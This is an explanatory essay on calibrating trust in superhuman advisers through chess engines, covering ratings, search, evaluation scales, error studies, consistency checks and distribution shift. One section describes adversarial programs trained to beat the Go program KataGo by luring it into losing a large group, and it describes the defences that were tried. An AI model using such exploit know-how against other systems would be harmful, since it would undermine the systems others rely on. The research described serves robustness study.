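# How far to trust a superhuman AI adviser: chess engines and the limits of their domain

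## What a chess engine's advice is, and what it means to trust it

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and recommends a move, usually with a number for how good the position is and a line of expected play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by the mid-2000s programs could beat any grandmaster. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that today's strongest engines play far better than Deep Blue did. Matches between people and engines are now rare. Players use engines mostly as advisers. After a game, they go through it with the engine to see where it would have moved differently.

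Suppose a club player does this and finds that at move 23, where she exchanged rooks, the engine recommends pushing a pawn. She studies the position for ten minutes and still prefers her own move. What should she believe about the pawn push, and what should she do the next time such a position comes up? These are separate questions, because she may believe the engine is right and still have good reason to exchange rooks, or she may copy the engine without knowing how likely it is to be right. Anyone advised by a system better than themselves faces both questions. Chess is a convenient place to study them because we can score the moves and nobody disputes that the engine is stronger.

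An engine of this kind is superhuman, meaning that it gets better results than the best humans. It still falls short of perfect play, which would mean choosing, in every position, a move that keeps the best achievable result.

### How large the gap is

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player a has rating R_a and player b has rating R_b, then the expected score of a is

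E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

where the expected score is the average result of a game, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A player who is 400 points ahead gets 1/(1 + 10^−1), or about 0.91. At 800 points the figure is 1/(1 + 10^−2), about 0.99. The formula leaves open how the score divides into wins and draws: an expected score of 0.75 could be three wins and a loss in four games, or two wins and two draws.

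According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen leads the December 2026 list of the international chess federation (FIDE) with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind him. The best-known engine lists come from CCRL, a group of volunteers who play programs against one another under standard conditions. The free program Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, led CCRL's May blitz list with 3792, give or take 10 points (CCRL, 2026).

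The engine's rating and Carlsen's cannot be compared directly, because a rating describes a player's results within one pool of opponents, and the two pools hardly ever meet. If they could be compared, the 988-point gap would give the engine an expected score of 0.997, and Carlsen could hope for one draw in about 150 games and would lose the rest. The level of a pool can be arbitrary. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 at Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting squares of the pieces, and 3829 at a related variant called Chess324. The 264-point difference doesn't show that the program is stronger at one variant than the other, since each list has its own opponents and its own baseline. The gap between the engine and Carlsen may also be inflated. Larry Kaufman, in the forum thread *a direct comparison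 of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, holds that rating gaps from games between computers overstate the gaps one would find on the human scale.

When the Stockfish team released version 11 in 2020, it estimated that the program, running on a four-core processor, could break even against the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game. This estimate did not come from a match, but the program has become much stronger since. In the team's own tests, version 19, from September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which gives it an expected score of up to 0.56 against that version.

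A rating averages over whole games, but the club player disagrees with the engine about one move. That difference matters more to her than the exact size of the rating gap. To know what the engine's superiority implies for the pawn push, she needs some idea of how the engine arrives at its recommendation.

### From a position to a recommendation

The engine first lists every legal move. For each of them it lists the opponent's legal replies, then its own answers to those, and so on down a branching tree. In most positions it cannot get anywhere near the end of the game, so it stops at some depth, and a neural network gives each position at the tips of the tree a score. The scores then pass back up. Where the opponent is to move, the engine assumes the reply that is best for the opponent; where its own side is to move, it assumes the move that is best for its own side. If V(s) is the value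 of position s to the side about to move, and s_a is the position after move a, then

V(s) = max over a of −V(s_a)

with the minus sign because whatever is good for one side is equally bad for the other. At the tips, V is simply the network's score. The recommended move is the one that attains the maximum in the position on the board.

Suppose the pawn push allows two sensible replies, worth +0.4 and +0.2 to our player, and the rook exchange allows two, worth +0.6 and −0.1. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for her, so the push is worth +0.2 and the exchange −0.1. The engine recommends the push, although the exchange could lead to the best of the four outcomes, which may well be the one she had in mind. The engine can reach this result without examining every reply. Once it has valued the push at +0.2 and found one reply to the exchange that leads to −0.1, it can skip the remaining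 replies, because the opponent can already make the exchange worse than the push. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, and it doesn't reduce accuracy.

Other shortcuts can make the engine miss a good move. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes two kinds in Stockfish 14. The program cuts off some branches early when their score is far below what the player can get elsewhere, and it searches moves late in its own ordering less deeply, on the assumption that it has sorted the good ones to the front. It repeats the whole search at increasing depth, so it will eventually correct a branch it dropped by mistake. But a reported depth of 30 half-moves does not mean that the engine has examined every line of that length, or even most of them.

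Stockfish's scoring has changed more than its search. Up to version 11, it scored positions by handwritten rules about such things as the placement and activity of the pieces. Version 12 added a small, fast neural network of a type invented for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and version 16.1 removed the last of the handwritten rules. The early network learned to predict the score the old rules would give after a moderately deep search, so Maharaj and colleagues think of it as a multiplier of search depth. For version 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of training positions, all rescored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, the other well-known open-source engine. Leela's evaluation is therefore not a fully independent check on Stockfish's.

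Leela does search in a different way. The project began as a volunteer effort to reproduce AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind never released, and it uses what programmers call Monte Carlo tree search. Its network is larger and slower and has two outputs: a value for the position, and for each legal move a prior probability P that the move deserves attention. The engine then runs a long series of simulations, each a walk down the tree from the position on the board. At every step it takes the move with the largest sum

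Q(s, a) + C(s) · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average value found so far behind move a, N counts how often the search has tried a move, and C sets the appetite for exploration. A move with a high prior gets an early look. As the visits mount up the second term shrinks, and the values actually found decide. At the end the engine recommends the move with the most visits. Stockfish, in short, examines an enormous number of positions cheaply, and Leela examines far fewer with more care over each.

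Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composition, shows how much the recommendation can depend on these details. It stumped several leading grandmasters in a Brussels press room in 1987 before Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White can force a win, but only through a sacrifice on the third move. Maharaj and colleagues gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14. After 77 seconds, at depth 30, it scored the position at −2.84, more or less lost for White, and the winning move was not among its top five choices. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it ranked the winning move first, with a score of +3.99. The program had probably sorted the sacrifice near the bottom of its list and searched it less deeply because the move gives up material at once. Leela, given a corrected version of the puzzle, still ranked the winning move fourth after searching 60 million positions, only 7.4% of them on that move. When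 the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the checkmate within 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million.

A single composed position, chosen because it is hard, doesn't show how often engines go wrong, and both programs have improved since 2021. It does show that an engine's evaluation reflects only what its search has found so far, and that an evaluation of −2.84 can look just as precise as one of +3.99.

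### What the number means

Taken literally, a chess engine's recommendation means that the move keeps the best result of any legal move if both sides continue to play at the engine's level. This condition applies because the engine scores moves in its search tree by assuming that each side will choose the move the engine would. The recommendation doesn't consider which move is easiest to handle or which one a particular opponent will find most unpleasant.

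The number beside the move needs more careful reading. Engines have traditionally given it in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so that +1.00 meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. But only the order of the scores matters for choosing a move, so an engine could stretch or squeeze its scale without changing that order and play exactly the same chess. Slides from the University at Buffalo make this point in warning that each program has its own centipawn scale. They note that Stockfish was once notorious for giving very high numbers in positions with only a moderate advantage.

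Stockfish has since tied its scale to results. Its documentation now defines +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 as equal chances for both sides with a draw nearly certain, as the Stockfish FAQ explains. If x is the evaluation in these new pawns, the chance of a win follows an S-shaped curve,

W(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/s))

The chance of a loss is W(−x), and the chance of a draw is the remainder. The number s sets how steep the curve is. *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (Next Chess Move, 2026), a log of Stockfish's development versions, includes a fit from 1 September 2026 that puts s at about 0.199 when the players have traded off roughly a quarter of the material. With that value, the curve gives the following chances.

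| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 0.75 |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.1% | 0.96 |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 1.00 |

The curve is steep around +1.00 and almost flat around zero, so our player's disagreement with the engine, +0.2 against −0.1, amounts to about one hundredth of a point per game.

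The developers fit the curve to games that Stockfish plays against itself. For one earlier fit, they took 2.5 million games at one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move and kept only those between versions of almost exactly equal strength, according to Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*. A refit in January 2026 used 3.1 million games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). An older description, Stockfish's *WDL model*, tied the 50% figure to move 32 of such games, whereas the present fit uses the material left on the board. A refit also changes the displayed evaluations without changing the engine's moves. In January, +1.00 equalled 385 of the program's internal units, and in September it equalled 304, so last winter's evaluations and this autumn's are on different scales.

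A post in the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* explains that, in practice, the chance of a win is the share of wins among positions that resemble this one in certain chosen respects, drawn from a certain collection of games. Changing either the respects or the collection changes the chance. Lichess, for example, converts the same centipawns into winning chances with a curve based on the games of human players rated around 2300, who are much stronger than the average club member. Its formula, as a user quotes it in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, gives 59% at +1.00, where Stockfish's curve gives an expected score of 0.75. The Lichess curve reaches 75% only at +3.00. The comparison is rough, since the Lichess constants may predate Stockfish's new scale, but the difference is far too large for that alone to explain.

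### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means the user's belief about how reliable an adviser is. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, whether that is following it, moving some way towards it, or ignoring it. The terms come from research on people who supervise automatic machinery. Muir wrote in 1987 that the supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust" (quoted in Cancro, Pan and Foulds, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, 2022), which means setting it to match the machine's trustworthiness and using the machine accordingly. Cancro and colleagues trace the idea through later work on automation, such as Lee and See (2004), and add that the supervisor has to do this case by case.

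A person can err by following wrong advice (overreliance) or by rejecting right advice (underreliance). Cancro and colleagues give a serious example of each. Operators who trusted the targeting system of a Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force jet. By one estimate, judges would have cut pre-trial detention by 41.9% with no increase in crime if they had agreed with a program's predictions of which defendants would fail to appear in court. Ideally, they write, a person accepts the advice where the machine is likely to do better and rejects it where the machine is likely to do worse. This ideal seems odd in chess at first, because a club player can almost never expect to judge better than the engine which move is stronger.

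Most of the difficulty lies in judging reliability case by case. Cancro and colleagues observe that knowing a system was right in 99% of its tests does not help anyone decide whether the present case is the one in a hundred. It also does not show whether the tests covered cases of this kind. An engine's first choice might be sound in 99.9% of ordinary positions but in only 10% of a rare blocked type that makes up one position in a hundred, for an average of about 99%. A player who trusts it at 99% in every position is right on average, but trusts it slightly too little in ordinary positions and far too much in the blocked ones.

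Calibrated trust is different from a calibrated probability, which is a property of the adviser's numbers. If an engine gives one side a 50% chance of winning in many positions, and that side wins half of the games, the number is well calibrated for that collection of games. Stockfish's +1.00 meets this standard more or less by construction. But a club player who reads it as "I will win half my games from here" has badly calibrated trust, because she has applied a true statement about engines to herself. A user can also have well-calibrated trust in a program whose numbers are badly calibrated. Some old versions gave inflated evaluations, and a player who knew this could ignore the size of the number, rely on the order of the moves, and trust the program exactly as much as it deserved. Better numbers from the adviser therefore help, but they don't settle what the user should believe.

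Chess researchers have paid little attention to calibration or to whether a person and an engine complement each other. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026 and list both topics among the gaps. Most of the groups deal with judging positions and choosing moves.

### Four ways to leave the domain

An adviser's domain is the range of inputs, rules, questions and users for which someone has shown it to be reliable. A level of trust that is appropriate inside the domain may be entirely inappropriate outside it, and a change in any of these four things can take the adviser outside.

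The position itself may be unusual. Engines are rated on their results in games, and a composed study such as Plaskett's, though legal chess, resembles very little that a player would meet in a tournament. A difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it now meets is called distribution shift. Cancro and colleagues advise users to give no weight to even high confidence when the system has probably never seen inputs of that sort. An engine gives little warning that a position is unfamiliar. Stockfish 19 checks its input more strictly than earlier versions and stops with an error message if the position is invalid, but a valid position can still be one that the network's training did not prepare it for.

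The rules may have changed. If two friends agree that stalemate counts as a win, an engine with the ordinary rules built in will still value stalemate at half a point and recommend moves on that basis, with evaluations given to two decimal places. A change of rules causes trouble when nobody has built in or tested the new rules, but it does not always take an engine out of its domain. Stockfish can play Fischer random chess, and the thousands of games behind Banks's list for that variant are good evidence that it plays it superbly.

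A chess engine computes something close to the best move against perfect replies. The user may instead want the move that gives a tired opponent the most chances to go wrong, or an opening they can learn in a few days. The engine will return the same move in every case, because its input doesn't include what the user wants to know.

Even when the question is the right one, the engine's answer may not hold for the person using it. An evaluation assumes that both sides will play the rest of the game as well as the engine would. In a position that an engine rates as equal, one side may be much easier for people to play, so their results can heavily favor that side. Suppose the pawn push is rated +0.2 only because of a quiet move that our player would have to find six turns later, when every alternative loses. She can fully trust that rating as a judgment of engine-level play and still choose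 to exchange rooks.

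## Errors that superhuman programs make in their own games

Even if the club player's position is ordinary, she wants the strongest move and she could handle whatever follows, the engine may still be wrong about the pawn push. Chess has no chance or hidden information, so perfect play from the starting position always gives the same result. Strong programs playing against themselves get different results from one game to the next, and *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) concludes that even the best programs of AlphaZero's type must make mistakes. Stockfish's history also suggests that strong programs make mistakes, since version 19 could not have outscored version 18 if version 18 already played perfectly.

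It is hard to measure how often superhuman chess programs err, because in most positions no human or program knows which moves are correct.

### Endgames with known answers

When only a few pieces are left, an engine's moves can be checked against an endgame tablebase, which lists every position with a given set of pieces and its result under perfect play. Programmers build a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The remaining positions are draws. Tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. As *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains, an engine finds strong moves in any position but can't guarantee that they are perfect, while a tablebase plays perfectly by lookup, but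 only in a small part of the game. Amateurs often make mistakes in that part, and even the best players in the world make a fair number.

Haque and colleagues used tablebases to check Leela's moves in nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. They tested every position in which the player to move could make a mistake, meaning a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Winning slowly did not count as a mistake. They tested an early, weak network and a much stronger one, each with no search and with 400 simulations per move. The mistake totals below are for the six four-piece endgames, which contain 20.6 million test positions.

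| | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network with search made one mistake in about 29,000 positions, and none at all in the 54,000 positions with three pieces.

These mistakes are unevenly spread. Of the 714, 423 came in king and pawn against king and pawn, and none in rook against rook. In queen against rook, where only 3.4% of positions are draws, the strong network without search erred in about 2% of drawn positions and 0.15% of won ones. The network also erred more often at distances from checkmate that are rare in the tablebase. Such positions may have been rare in its training too, but the researchers left that question to later work.

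In one of their examples, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network gives the pawn move a slightly higher prior probability, 35.6% against 34.8%, but it also gives a better value to the position after the king move. A short search therefore recommends the king move, which is worse than the network's first guess, and it still does so after 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 the search is deep enough to confirm that the pawn move wins, and from 2,700 on it recommends that move.

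People using engines today are unlikely to see these particular mistakes, because engines can look up such endgames in a tablebase. The researchers also allowed very little search because their computing power was limited. But four-piece endgames are about the simplest positions in chess. A search is far less likely to reach the end of the game from a position with twenty pieces, so one in 29,000 can't be used as an estimate of the error rate there.

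*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested the networks of Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 on endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. With bishop and knight against a lone pawn, Stockfish's network erred in 4.3% of won positions and 7.5% of drawn ones. Some of the errors look strange to a human. With queen and rook against a pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where White was attacking the pawn, and people rarely miss a chance to take an opponent's last pawn. A search of 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' mistakes in the four cases that were retested. Both engines were set to a rating of 2850, well below full strength, which may have caused some of the errors.

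### Strong play and perfect play in solved games

Connect Four is small enough for an exact solver to check every move from the start of the game. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained agents by AlphaZero's method, had them play 60 full games against themselves, and compared each move with the solver's choice. The agents matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves (78.5%), and every game contained at least one error. In 56 positions reached by random moves, they matched it on 33 (58.9%).

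The solver scores faster wins higher, so a winning move counts as a miss if a faster win was available. This makes the test stricter than the one for Leela. But some misses were real errors. In a game that Kong and colleagues print move by move, the agent opens in the sixth column, which loses against perfect play, when the centre column would have won. On average, the first miss came within the first two moves.

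These were small agents, trained on 20 rounds of 700 games, and Kong and colleagues report neither a rating nor any games against outside opponents, so their results don't measure how well a top engine plays. They do show that training by self-play can settle into competent play that is still some way from perfect. When the researchers added the solver's best moves to the training signal, the match rate in full games rose to 84.9%, but the agents still played no perfect game.

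A perfect game requires very high accuracy on every move. The Connect Four games lasted about 36 moves on average, counting both sides. If each move independently had a 99% chance of being right, about 70% of games (0.99^36) would be free of error. At 78.5% per move, only about 1 in 6,000 would be. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

This kind of learning seems to fail altogether in some games. Nim is the best-known impartial game, meaning one in which both players have the same moves available. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With perfect play, the player to move loses if every column has an even number of ones when the heap sizes are written in binary, and wins otherwise. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) are therefore lost for the player to move, while heaps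 of 3, 5 and 7 can be won by taking one counter from the heap of 7. Because a single counter can change who wins, Nim is difficult for a network that judges a position by its similarity to others.

Chomp, the other game that Kong and colleagues studied, is also impartial. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying on one arm whatever the opponent does on the other. The agent does this in the printed games on square boards. The strategy fails on a 10 by 11 board, where the agent's opening move was wrong in all 60 games. It found a winning move only 47.4% of the times that one existed.

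Some chess positions require the same sort of counting as impartial games, though chess is not one itself. For instance, the player who first runs out of harmless moves must make a harmful one. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) presents chess positions in which Leela has trouble finding the winning move because of this counting.

### Checking an engine without a referee

Most positions that a player would want advice on have no exact solution. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a way to find errors there all the same. Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell that two answers cannot both be right. If f(x) is the engine's answer to x, a consistency check has the form

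P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where P is a relation between questions that a human can verify, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers. If P holds and Q fails, at least one of the engine's answers is wrong.

Four such checks tested Leela 0.29 with 400 simulations per position. The engine's evaluation should not change after a forced move, where only one move is legal. It should also stay the same after the engine's own recommended move, apart from a small drift as the remaining game gets shorter and less uncertain. Swapping the two players' set-ups should not change the evaluation for the player whose turn it is. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation either.

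Suppose an engine evaluates a position with White to move at +0.40 for White on Leela's scale, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the two sides swap positions and Black is to move, only the colours have changed, so the true value for the player to move is the same. If the engine now gives that player 0.00, its two errors must add up to at least 0.40, whatever the true value is. At least one of the evaluations is therefore off by 0.20 or more, which is at least a tenth of a point in expected score.

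The check doesn't show which evaluation is wrong. It also doesn't show that the recommended move is wrong, since the engine may well have chosen the same push on both boards. Passing the check doesn't prove much either, because an engine that gave 0.00 to every position would pass all four checks.

Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games for each check except rotation and reflection, for which they generated 200,000 positions at random. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should have agreed differed by more than the stated amount.

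| Check on Leela | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures are rare, but some are severe. In a position from a master game, Leela wrongly put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that let White force checkmate. When Leela evaluated the position after that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

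More search reduces these failures, but slowly. With eight times as many simulations, failures of the recommended-move check fell to between a third and a seventh of their earlier number, depending on the threshold. The decline is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, cutting the failures to a hundredth would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

The failure rate also depends heavily on how the test positions are chosen. The researchers tried a program that bred new positions from those on which Leela had been least consistent. Among 50,000 positions, with 1,600 simulations each, it found two to three times as many differences above 0.25 as random sampling did, and at least eight times as many above 0.75.

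Stockfish 15.1 also sometimes failed each of the four checks. With its neural network, its evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of the recommended-move tests and 4.7% of the swaps. These rates are much higher than Leela's but not directly comparable, because Stockfish gives a win or a loss a probability of 100% well before it has found a forced checkmate, which stretches the differences. Stockfish's old handwritten rules were more consistent than the network when they had enough extra search to play as strongly. They lost this advantage with equal search, which the researchers call slight evidence that the extra search mattered more than the quality of the evaluation.

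All these figures are for engines from around the start of 2023. Stockfish has since reached version 19, and its failure rates may now be quite different. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, studying how stable their chess evaluations are under geometric changes to the board.

### Where search runs out and where evaluation misleads

Stockfish 14 first evaluated the position in Plaskett's Puzzle as lost, but with more time it found the win. In the corrected version of the puzzle, White forces checkmate in 30 half-moves. Maharaj and colleagues found that Stockfish needed a reported depth of 37 and about 24 minutes to see it. Leela missed it even with, by their estimate, 34 times as much computing power as a fair match would have allowed. Its network gave the winning first move a prior probability of 7.4%, compared with 15.8% for another move. The search could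 not correct this because the sacrifice gains nothing until checkmate, so the line looks bad if the search stops even one step earlier.

A different kind of problem is the fortress, a position in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. In the simplest case, White has a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a bare king, a material lead worth about four pawns. But if the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to the corner where the pawn would promote, and the black king reaches that corner, White can never drive it out, and every serious attempt ends in stalemate.

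A tablebase settles this example, but many fortresses have a dozen or more pieces and locked chains of pawns. Suppose the network scores one of these at +3.00 because of the extra material. The search then looks for a line in which the weaker side wins material back, doesn't find one, and passes +3.00 up the tree. It would have to look much further ahead to prove the draw. The rules allow a player to claim a draw after fifty moves by each side (100 half-moves) without a capture or a pawn move, and a search to depth 40 stops long before that. Consistency checks may not help either, because the score can be +3.00 both before and after the recommended move and be wrong both times.

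Misjudging a fortress may do little harm once it is on the board, since most moves keep the draw. The error matters more a few moves earlier, when the stronger side may have a choice between a line the engine rates at +3.00, which leads to the fortress, and one it rates at +2.00, which wins. An engine that misses the fortress will recommend the first. It may also advise the weaker side against the only defence that holds. Networks can learn to recognise some fortresses. It is hard to measure how often today's engines misjudge the others, because most of those positions have too many pieces for a tablebase.

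### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

The largest known errors by a superhuman game program come from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is much better than any professional.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned from games against KataGo, whereas an ordinary Go program learns from games against itself. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%.

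One Go program that loses to amateurs beats KataGo by drawing it into a position where a large ring of KataGo's own stones is about to be captured, and KataGo doesn't react in time. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The Elo formula can't account for this result, because it rates every player on a single scale, on which a player who loses to amateurs should have practically no chance against KataGo.

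*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against a weakness simple enough for an amateur to understand. KataGo's developer had already trained the program on positions that expose the weakness. The researchers put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and the defender then trained against them. They also built a new Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. Then they trained opponents against each of the three programs. The table shows how often these opponents won when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move. That is far more than the two versions of KataGo need to be superhuman, and far more than the new program needs to reach the level of top humans.

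| Defence | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|
| Added training positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The defences partly worked. A KataGo trained on the added positions never lost to the original attacker, and after the nine rounds one of the new opponents won 81% of its games when the program used a modest search but only 4% when the search was eight times as large. Each defence worked best against the attacks it had been prepared for. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with a ring of another size or different stones inside it. KataGo's developer makes this point in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the work, and suspects that it matters little which variant an attacker finds. On this reading, the program has one deep misunderstanding that training has not removed.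 Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn about a danger that neither side creates.

The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for the current one. Neither team attacked a chess engine. A player who wants advice on her own games also faces less risk than the win rates suggest, because her opponents have not spent months training against her adviser. But the Go results show that a superhuman program can also go wrong on problems that people can solve.

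### What strength says about one move

A rating is calculated from game results, and an error changes a result only if the opponent exploits it. In the Connect Four games of Kong and colleagues, the player to move was in a lost position 814 times, and went on to win in 117 of these cases. Top engines exploit far more errors than these small agents do, but an error that none of them can exploit does not affect their ratings. KataGo, for example, had its weakness throughout the games that established its strength.

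Ratings also measure play only in positions that the players steer into, while an adviser has to assess any position it is given. The Chomp agents that trained with the solver's help played 60 perfect games out of 60 on the 10 by 11 board, but in positions reached by random moves they found a winning move only 29 times out of 35. A club player's games contain many positions that an engine would have avoided. Chess engines seem to cope fairly well with positions they did not choose. In the consistency tests, which used master games, Leela's evaluation moved by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in only about one position in 3,000.

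The engine rates the pawn push only about a hundredth of a point per game above the rook exchange, or 0.02 on Leela's scale. In a fifth of the positions that Fluri and colleagues tested, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 after it played the move it recommended. A longer search would reduce this, and errors in the evaluations of two moves from the same position may partly cancel out. Still, the engine's strength gives the club player very good reason to believe that the push is not a blunder, but much weaker reason to believe that it is better than her exchange.

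## What happens outside the domain, and whether the system can tell

Leela's rate of one large inconsistency in 3,000 positions comes from positions in master games. The club player can expect a similar rate only if her games produce the same kinds of positions in similar proportions.

### An error rate belongs to a mix of cases

Take again the engine that errs in 0.1% of ordinary positions but in 90% of a rare blocked type, and so in about 1% overall when one position in a hundred is blocked. Now suppose the club player takes up an opening that leads to a blocked position three times in ten. Her error rate becomes

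0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 90% ≈ 27%

The engine is the same and is no worse than before at either kind of position. In general, the overall error rate is Σ λ_k e_k, where λ_k is the share of cases of type k and e_k is the error rate on that type. A single published figure gives only this sum, not the shares or the error rate on each type.

A user who knows how her cases differ from the test cases can correct for the difference with importance weighting, which counts each test case according to how common its kind is among her cases relative to the test. Here a blocked position would count 30 times and an ordinary one about 0.7 times. But a test of 1,000 positions would contain only about ten blocked ones, and nearly all of the new estimate would depend on those ten. If the test contained none, weighting could not correct the estimate.

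Weighting also assumes that the right answers have stayed the same. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses the term covariate shift for cases where the inputs change but the rule that links an input to its right answer does not. The player's new opening causes this kind of shift. But if she and a friend agree that stalemate wins, a different move is now best in some positions, even if the same positions come up as often as before. She can't work out the new error rate from old test results, however she weights them, because the testers marked the moves by the old rules.

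### Chess under other rules

Castling lets a player move the king to safety behind its pawns and bring a rook towards the centre in a single move. If two players agree to play without it, the starting position looks the same, so the effect on the engine depends on what the user enters. The standard notation for a chess position has a field for castling rights. If the user clears it, the engine searches only moves that the new rules allow, but its input is a position that hardly ever occurs in an ordinary game, with a full board and neither king able to castle. If the user leaves the field alone, the engine scores positions as if the kings could still castle. The notation has no field for the value of stalemate, so if the players change that rule, the engine still calculates by the old one whatever the user enters.

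In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaZero from scratch for ordinary chess and for each of nine rule changes. They then estimated piece values under each set of rules by fitting the results of 10,000 fast games to the difference in the number of pieces on each side. The table gives some of these values in pawns.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
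|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In ordinary chess, a player who gives up a knight for two pawns loses about a pawn's worth of material. When pawns can also move sideways, the same exchange gains slightly, and the retrained AlphaZero often made it. Removing castling has a smaller effect. Giving up a rook for a bishop and two pawns loses 0.30 pawns under ordinary rules and gains 0.11 without castling. These are rough estimates, and a reversal this small may not be real. But the preference behind the club player's pawn push is equally small, and she has no reason to think it would hold under the changed rules.

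Openings change as well. In ordinary chess, when White opens by advancing the king's pawn, AlphaZero tends to answer with the Berlin Defence, in which White's main fourth move is to castle. Without castling, that line disappears. The estimated number of plausible ways to play the next 20 half-moves, based on the network's prior probabilities, rises from about 20 billion to about 810 billion.

Some knowledge carries over when the rules change. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, judged that counting stalemate as a win hardly affects the opening and middlegame. Much less carries over if pawns can move only one square at a time. The network retrained under that rule gave four one-square pawn moves a combined 60% of its prior probability for the first move, while the ordinary network gave them 13%.

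Tomašev and colleagues did not have the ordinary network play under the new rules, so their results don't show how much strength it would lose. They also had trouble measuring the strength of the new networks, because no other strong players of these variants existed. They assumed that the networks were about equally strong, since most rule changes were minor, and relied on Kramnik's opinion of the games. After a rule change, a user may therefore have no relevant track record for either the old system or a new one.

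### Storms stronger than any in the training data

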